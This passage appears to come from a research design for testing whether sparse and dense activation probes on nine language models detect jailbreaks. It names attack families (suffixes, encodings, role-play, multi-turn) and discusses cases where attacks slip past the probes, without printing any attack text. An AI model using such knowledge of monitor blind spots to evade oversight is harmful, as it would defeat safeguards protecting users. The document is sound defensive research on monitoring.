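Every harmful request needs a harmless counterpart with similar wording, as in the minimal pairs that Wu and Wei used, and both should get the same jailbreak. This is simple for templates, suffixes and encodings. For translation, the same system should translate both requests. For rewrites, one language model should rewrite both with the same instruction, and someone should then check that the labels are still correct. For multi-turn attacks, both conversations should have the same number of messages and a similar build-up.

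Twins can still differ in unintended ways. If a language model writes only the harmless twins, a probe could learn to recognise that model's style, so the same model should write both. Wu and Wei also tracked words, such as "never", that kept appearing in only the harmful or only the harmless twins, and used them in the other kind in later pairs.

The data should include other hard negatives, such as harmless questions from XSTest that sound alarming and ordinary messages from real users. Some should appear without a jailbreak, because a probe that handles harmless role-play well may still flag a plain question about killing a computer process.

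### Recording which attacks succeed

All nine models should receive the same prompts, so that differences in results can't come from differences in the attacks. This requires searching for suffixes on a separate model and reusing them on all nine. The design measures robustness only to fixed attacks, so adaptive attacks need a separate test.

Researchers also need to record whether each attack succeeded on each model. Otherwise, differences in attack success rates could look like differences between probes. Suppose two models each have a probe that catches 95% of failed attacks and 60% of successful ones. On the first model, 80% of attacks succeed, so its probe catches 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67% overall. On the second, only 20% succeed, so its probe catches 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 95% = 88%. The second probe seems much better, although both work equally well on each kind of attack.

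### Controls

A good score from a sparse probe could have several explanations that have nothing to do with harm features. Each control tests one of them, on the same splits:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Dense probe | A poor sparse result comes from hard data or a weak signal in the model |
| Word-count classifier | Wording alone explains the result |
| 128 principal components | Any short summary of the activation would do as well |
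| 128 raw neurons | Picking the best entries of the original activation would do as well |
| SAE with random weights | A large set of arbitrary features would do as well |
| Shuffled labels | Information about the test labels has leaked into training |

Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. They summarise an activation in a few numbers without using labels. Outperforming principal components is only modest evidence for SAEs, because harm may lie along directions where activations vary little, which principal components leave out.

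The raw neurons are single entries of the activation vector, selected by the same rule as the SAE features. This comparison still favours the SAE, because the 128 features are chosen from 65,536 candidates and the 128 neurons from only 4,096, so the SAE has more chances of including useful ones. Comparing the SAE with one that has random weights removes that advantage, because both have the same number of candidates.

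The random SAE may be hard to beat. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while keeping part of each one random. In one version, they froze the feature directions at their random starting values and trained the rest. On standard sparse-probing tasks, the partly random SAEs scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. If the same happened with harm, a good sparse probe would be little evidence that the SAE had learned a concept of harm.

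The difference may appear only when the probe uses few features. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built a feature dictionary for Gemma 3 4B without training, from the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into predicted words. With 50 features, the dictionary matched trained SAEs in three of the four places tested. With a single feature, it matched them in only one, layer 19. The random control should therefore run with 16 features as well as 128.

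Researchers can check the procedure itself by shuffling the labels. They randomly choose which twin in each pair to call harmful, then repeat every step, including feature selection. The AUROC should then be close to 0.5. In an SAE with 65,536 features, about 66 will differ between the randomly labelled groups at the 0.001 significance level by chance. If researchers accidentally include the test prompts in feature selection, those chance differences will make the probe look better than guessing.

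This check can't catch every mistake, but it costs little compared with discovering one after publication, as Mitra did.

Another control is to run existing probes on two collections of harmless text. A harm probe should not separate the two. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried this with two of their probes. Their early-layer probe separated the collections with an AUROC of 0.866, but harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643. They conclude that this probe mostly detects topics.

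### Counting the fits

The main comparison multiplies five factors:

3 families × 3 sizes × 6 held-out attack families × 2 representations × 5 seeds = 540 probe fits

The two representations are the full activation and the 128 SAE features. A seed is a number that sets the random choices in a run. Fitting a logistic regression on the same data usually gives the same result, so each of the five runs should use its own seed to draw a new sample of training pairs and train a new SAE. Otherwise, all five runs could share the flaws of a single SAE.

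The controls and the matched features add more fits:

| Part of the test | Calculation | Fits |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse and dense probes | 9 models × 6 attacks × 2 × 5 seeds | 540 |
| Principal components, raw neurons and random SAE | 9 × 6 × 3 × 5 | 810 |
| Shuffled labels for sparse and dense probes | 9 × 6 × 2 × 5 | 540 |
| Word counts, which need no language model | 6 × 5 | 30 |
| Matched and random features on the other eight models | 8 × 6 × 2 × 5 | 480 |
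| Total | | 2,400 |

Fomin reports that a logistic regression takes minutes to fit for each held-out dataset. At five minutes each, 2,400 fits would take 200 hours on one machine, and they can run in parallel. Repeating the sparse probe with 16 features and with all features would add 540 fits. Each language model has to process the prompts only once, because researchers can save and reuse the activations.

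Training the SAEs takes more compute. Using five seeds for each of nine models would require 45 SAEs at a single depth. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU to train an SAE on 500 million tokens. At that rate, 45 SAEs would take about 22 days on one A100. The 27B models would take longer, and so would a random control with trained parts.

### A version for a small budget

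Public SAEs make a much cheaper test possible within one family. Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 at 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B. With three held-out attack families and three seeds, the main comparison needs:

1 family × 4 sizes × 3 held-out attack families × 2 representations × 3 seeds = 72 probe fits

Role-play, rewrites and encodings would be good attacks to test because they disguise a request in very different ways. The controls to keep are the word-count classifier, shuffled labels and an SAE with all-random weights, which needs no training. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra training runs for one combination of width and sparsity, so using that combination would let the test vary the SAE's seed.

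This version can't support conclusions about other model families. It could show whether the gap between sparse and dense probes stays the same from 1B to 27B in Gemma 3, but not in Qwen or Ministral. It could also match features between Gemma models of different sizes, but not between families. It is less informative about jailbreaks in general because it leaves out suffixes, multi-turn attacks and translation.

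To compare model families instead of sizes, one could test the smallest model from each of the three families. This takes 54 fits with the same attacks and seeds, but it requires new SAEs and would not support a conclusion about size.

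## How should such a test be measured and interpreted?

Researchers should report AUROC, recall at a 1% false-positive rate, results for each attack, and recall on successful attacks. Thousands of prompts can make each model's result precise, but support for a general claim about language models depends on how many models the test includes.

### What to report

Researchers need both AUROC and recall at a 1% false-positive rate because one can improve while the other worsens. For example, asking Llama to classify messages as "A" or "B" raised AUROC but lowered recall.

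Researchers should set the threshold using harmless prompts that aren't in the test set, then report how many of the test's harmless prompts the probe flags at that threshold. For example, Alotaibi and Ahmed set a threshold for 1% false alarms, but the probe flagged 26% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark and 15% in another.

An average over attacks or datasets can hide a failure on one of them. When David and Fomin appended an instruction to read the message carefully, average AUROC on Llama fell by only 0.4 points. But AUROC fell by 19.4 points on one set of prompt injections, while it rose by 8.7 on another set and by 7.5 on HarmBench.

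Reporting each attack separately makes a false discovery more likely. Nine models and six attacks give 54 comparisons of sparse and dense probes, so about three would pass a 5% significance test by luck even if the probes were equally good. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. In 19% of the simulations, at least one comparison wrongly showed a difference. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%.

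### Detection among attacks that worked

Because some blocked attacks would have failed anyway, researchers should also calculate

recall on successful attacks = successful attacks flagged / all successful attacks

where an attack is successful if the model gives a harmful answer without the probe in place.

This figure can be based on very few prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed had 74 successful attacks per 100 requests on Vicuna and 15 on Llama-2. If a probe catches 60% of successful attacks, the standard error (the typical sampling error) is about 6 percentage points with 74 attacks and 13 with 15. Every such result should appear with the number of successful attacks.

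Recall comparisons are fairest between two probes on the same model, because both are tested on the same successful attacks. Different prompts jailbreak different models, so higher recall on one model may only mean that its successful attacks were easier to detect.

The labels also need checking. Alotaibi and Ahmed's automatic grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second grader found 167 of those harmful. Counting the grader's refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 points in most conditions. One of the researchers also labelled 618 answers, most of them difficult cases, and judged 494 harmful. The automatic labels had identified only 69% of those.

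### Sampling error at a 1% false-positive rate

The standard error of a measured false-positive rate is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true rate and n is the number of harmless prompts. At a true rate of 1%, it is about 1 percentage point with 100 prompts and 0.1 points with 10,000.

With only 100 harmless prompts, the sampling error on a 1% false-positive rate is about as large as the rate itself. A probe that actually flags 3% of harmless prompts has about a one-in-five chance of flagging at most one of the 100 and appearing to meet the 1% target.

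Errors in the threshold also affect recall. In the earlier example where only the harmful scores dropped, recall was 37% at a 1% false-positive rate. If the threshold instead flagged 0.5% of harmless prompts, recall would be 28%, and at 2% it would be 48%. Small threshold errors could therefore make two equally good probes look very different.

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Prompts that share a template or a topic often get similar scores, so they provide less information. In Mandujano Reyes's simulations, accounting for such clusters made the standard error 1.4 to 2.1 times as large on average. If the standard error doubles, 10,000 prompts give the same precision as 2,500 independent ones.

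### Why the number of models matters

A sign test shows that results from only a few models are weak evidence that one probe is better than another. The test gives the probability of results at least as one-sided as those observed if each probe were equally likely to win on every model. When the same probe wins on all n models, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

| Number of models | p if all favour one probe | p if one disagrees |
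|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.219 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 0.039 |

Even if sparse probes do better on all five models, the result misses the usual 0.05 significance threshold. More prompts wouldn't change that, because they would only make each model's result more certain. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of programs written by language models, likewise treats its 320 model calls as only 16 independent units. It draws no general conclusion about models because it tested just two.

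The sign test also assumes the models are independent. Models from one family usually share much of their design and training data, so three Gemma models are weaker evidence than three unrelated ones. If the models within each family always agreed, nine models from three families would amount to three independent results, with a p-value of 0.25 instead of 0.004.

Models with different names aren't necessarily independent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared models' weights and found that Mistral's Miqu-70B is not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B.

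Researchers can check whether a result depends on which model represents each family. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) did this by repeatedly drawing one model per family and refitting its regression. With three models in each of three families, there are only 27 possible draws, so researchers can try them all. Drawing one model per family prevents a family with many models from dominating the result, but three families are still a small sample.

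Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, recommends that the analysis treat models as fixed when the conclusion concerns only the models tested, and as a random sample when it concerns models in general. Thousands of prompts can provide strong evidence about the tested models, but a test meant to support a claim about models in general would benefit more from additional model families than from additional prompts.

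Adding models improves reliability more than repeating the same test. In Kishore's simulated example, where language models graded written answers, the reliability score was 0.74 with one model, 0.78 with five runs of that model, and 0.87 with one run each of three models.

### Separating size from representation

A mixed-effects model can estimate the gap between sparse and dense probes and how it changes with size. It combines fixed effects, which apply to all the data, with random effects, which allow groups such as families to differ:

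log(1 − AUROC) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂L + β₃SL + family + model + attack + error

S is 1 for a sparse probe and 0 for a dense one. L is log₂(parameters / 8 billion), so it is 0 for an 8B model and rises by 1 each time the parameter count doubles.

The outcome is the logarithm of the probe's error (1 − AUROC) because AUROC can't exceed 1, and Wu and Wei point out that this limit can make steady progress appear to level off. On the logarithmic scale, going from 0.90 to 0.95 counts the same as going from 0.98 to 0.99, since both halve the error. A perfect AUROC means zero error, which has no logarithm, so researchers need a rule for that case, such as counting half of one harmful–harmless pair as misordered.

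The table uses invented values to show what each coefficient means.

| Coefficient | Question | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₁ | How do the probes compare at 8B? | 0.30 | The sparse probe's error is 35% higher |
| β₂ | How does the dense probe change with size? | −0.15 | Its error falls by 14% per doubling |
| β₃ | Does the relative gap change with size? | −0.05 | The ratio of sparse to dense error falls by 5% per doubling |

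With these values, the sparse probe's error is 1.35 times the dense probe's at 8B and 1.22 times at 32B.

The gap between two probes can shrink as a difference but stay the same as a ratio. Suppose the dense probe's error falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the sparse probe's from 0.14 to 0.07. The difference in AUROC halves, from 0.04 to 0.02, but the sparse probe still makes 1.4 times as many ranking errors, so β₃ is zero. Researchers who report a shrinking gap should therefore say whether they mean the difference or the ratio.

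The random effects should let the average error and the gap between sparse and dense probes vary by family, model and attack. They should also let the size trend vary by family. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which combines studies of automatic grading, found that letting only the averages vary can make conclusions too optimistic. Leaving out a needed term can also make conclusions too cautious. When Mandujano Reyes first omitted the effect of individual questions, the standard error for comparing two models was 0.0157, compared with 0.0130 in the full analysis.

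Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, used a similar statistical model to test whether larger language models have a smaller gap between their accuracy in English and in other languages. Larger models were more accurate overall. Their estimated gap was slightly smaller, but the interval for the interaction included zero, so the researchers concluded that there was no reliable evidence of narrowing.

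Three families are too few to estimate how much families vary in general. In Kishore's example, which also had three groups, the 95% interval for the variance between models ran from 0.020 to 4.136, a roughly 200-fold range. It is safest to report each family's gap and size trend separately and limit the conclusions to those three families.

### No significant difference does not mean equal

A small or noisy test may find no significant difference simply because it can't detect one. An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual procedure, which uses two one-sided tests:

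1. Before the experiment, choose the smallest difference that would matter, such as 0.02 AUROC.
2. Test whether the data rule out a dense lead of 0.02 or more.
3. Test whether they rule out a sparse lead of 0.02 or more.
4. Call the probes equivalent only if both tests succeed.

At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.02 and 0.02. The table shows two possible results from nine models, treated as independent for simplicity. In both, the dense probe leads by 0.010 on average.

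| Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | −0.013 to 0.033 | −0.009 to 0.029 | Neither a difference nor equivalence |
| 0.004 | 0.001 to 0.019 | 0.003 to 0.017 | A difference, but too small to matter |

Testing the hypothesis that sparse probes match dense ones requires only the second step, because a large advantage for sparse probes wouldn't count against it. Testing the hypothesis that the gap doesn't depend on model size requires an equivalence test on β₃ with its own margin, not just an interval for β₃ that includes zero.

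The margin should reflect a practical consequence. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back-pain research, where the margin is 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale because patients start to report feeling slightly better at that point. For probes, researchers could base the margin on how many extra missed attacks an operator would accept.

Each measure needs its own equivalence test. On Llama, David and Fomin found the labels "A" and "B" equivalent to the real ones within 2 AUROC points, but recall was 28 points lower with "A" and "B".

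### Variation between runs

The same prompt can produce slightly different activations in two runs of the same model. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result, and that order can depend on the batch size (the number of prompts processed together). The number format also matters, because some formats round more coarsely.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then ran them with different batch sizes and number formats to test how much these settings affect the results. When the probes read the prompt, only 0.076% of their classifications changed, and accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points.

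Probes that read the model's answer were less stable, because a tiny rounding difference can change the next word and, with it, the rest of the answer. At the 20th generated token, 2.76% of verdicts changed. The share was 0.15% when the sampled tokens matched and 12.9% when they didn't, so nearly all the changes came from differences in the generated text.

Accuracy did not reflect most of these changes because new errors and new correct answers largely cancelled out. It changed by only 0.31 points on average at the 20th token. AUROC changed by at most 0.05 points, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate by at most 0.34. Researchers should therefore also report how many individual verdicts differ between two runs.

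Rounding should matter little in a test whose probes read the end of the prompt, but Khatri tested only spam detection and film-review sentiment. Harm probes may be more sensitive to rounding because they face harder examples and stricter thresholds. Khatri also did not test SAEs, and sparse probes may be more sensitive because a small change can switch a feature on or off when it is near its cut-off.

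Researchers should run all the models in the same number format and record the batch size. Gemma-3 4B's activations became too large to represent in the 16-bit format float16, so Khatri had to discard those results.

Khatri trained each probe only once, so the study can't show whether rounding matters more than retraining. Running the test with five seeds would allow that comparison but wouldn't increase the number of models.

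Publishing the code and every probe's score on every prompt would let others recalculate the results and find errors like those that undermined Mitra's experiments.

### What different results would mean

The table assumes that the controls worked as intended, for example that probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

| Result | Reasonable conclusion | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
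| The dense probe leads by more than the margin on all nine models | Dense probes work better on these models with these SAEs | Whether a better SAE would close the gap |
| The data rule out a dense lead larger than the margin on every model | Sparse probes match dense ones on these models and attacks | Whether this holds in other families |
| The interval includes both zero and differences larger than the margin | The test is inconclusive | Which probe is better |
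| The sparse probe wins in one family only | Sparse probes can win, but the advantage isn't general | Whether the models or their SAEs explain it |
| The dense probe's relative lead shrinks with size in all three families | Sparse probes catch up over the sizes tested | Whether they would overtake dense probes on larger models |
| Sparse probes detect harm well on every model, but their features don't match | The method works on each model, but researchers must select features again each time | Whether the features represent the same concepts in different forms |
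| Matched features detect harm much better than random ones on every model | Features with counterparts in other models carry some of the harm signal | Whether the models use those features in the same way |
| Matched features do no better than random ones | There is no evidence that matching helps | Whether a better matching method would |
| AUROC is high, but recall at 1% false positives is low | The probe ranks prompts well but misses many attacks at a strict threshold | Whether different training would help |
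| The average is good, but one attack gets through | The probe handles the other attacks tested | Which unfamiliar attacks would also get through |
| Recall is high overall but low among successful attacks | The probe mostly catches attacks that would have failed | Whether training on successful attacks would help |
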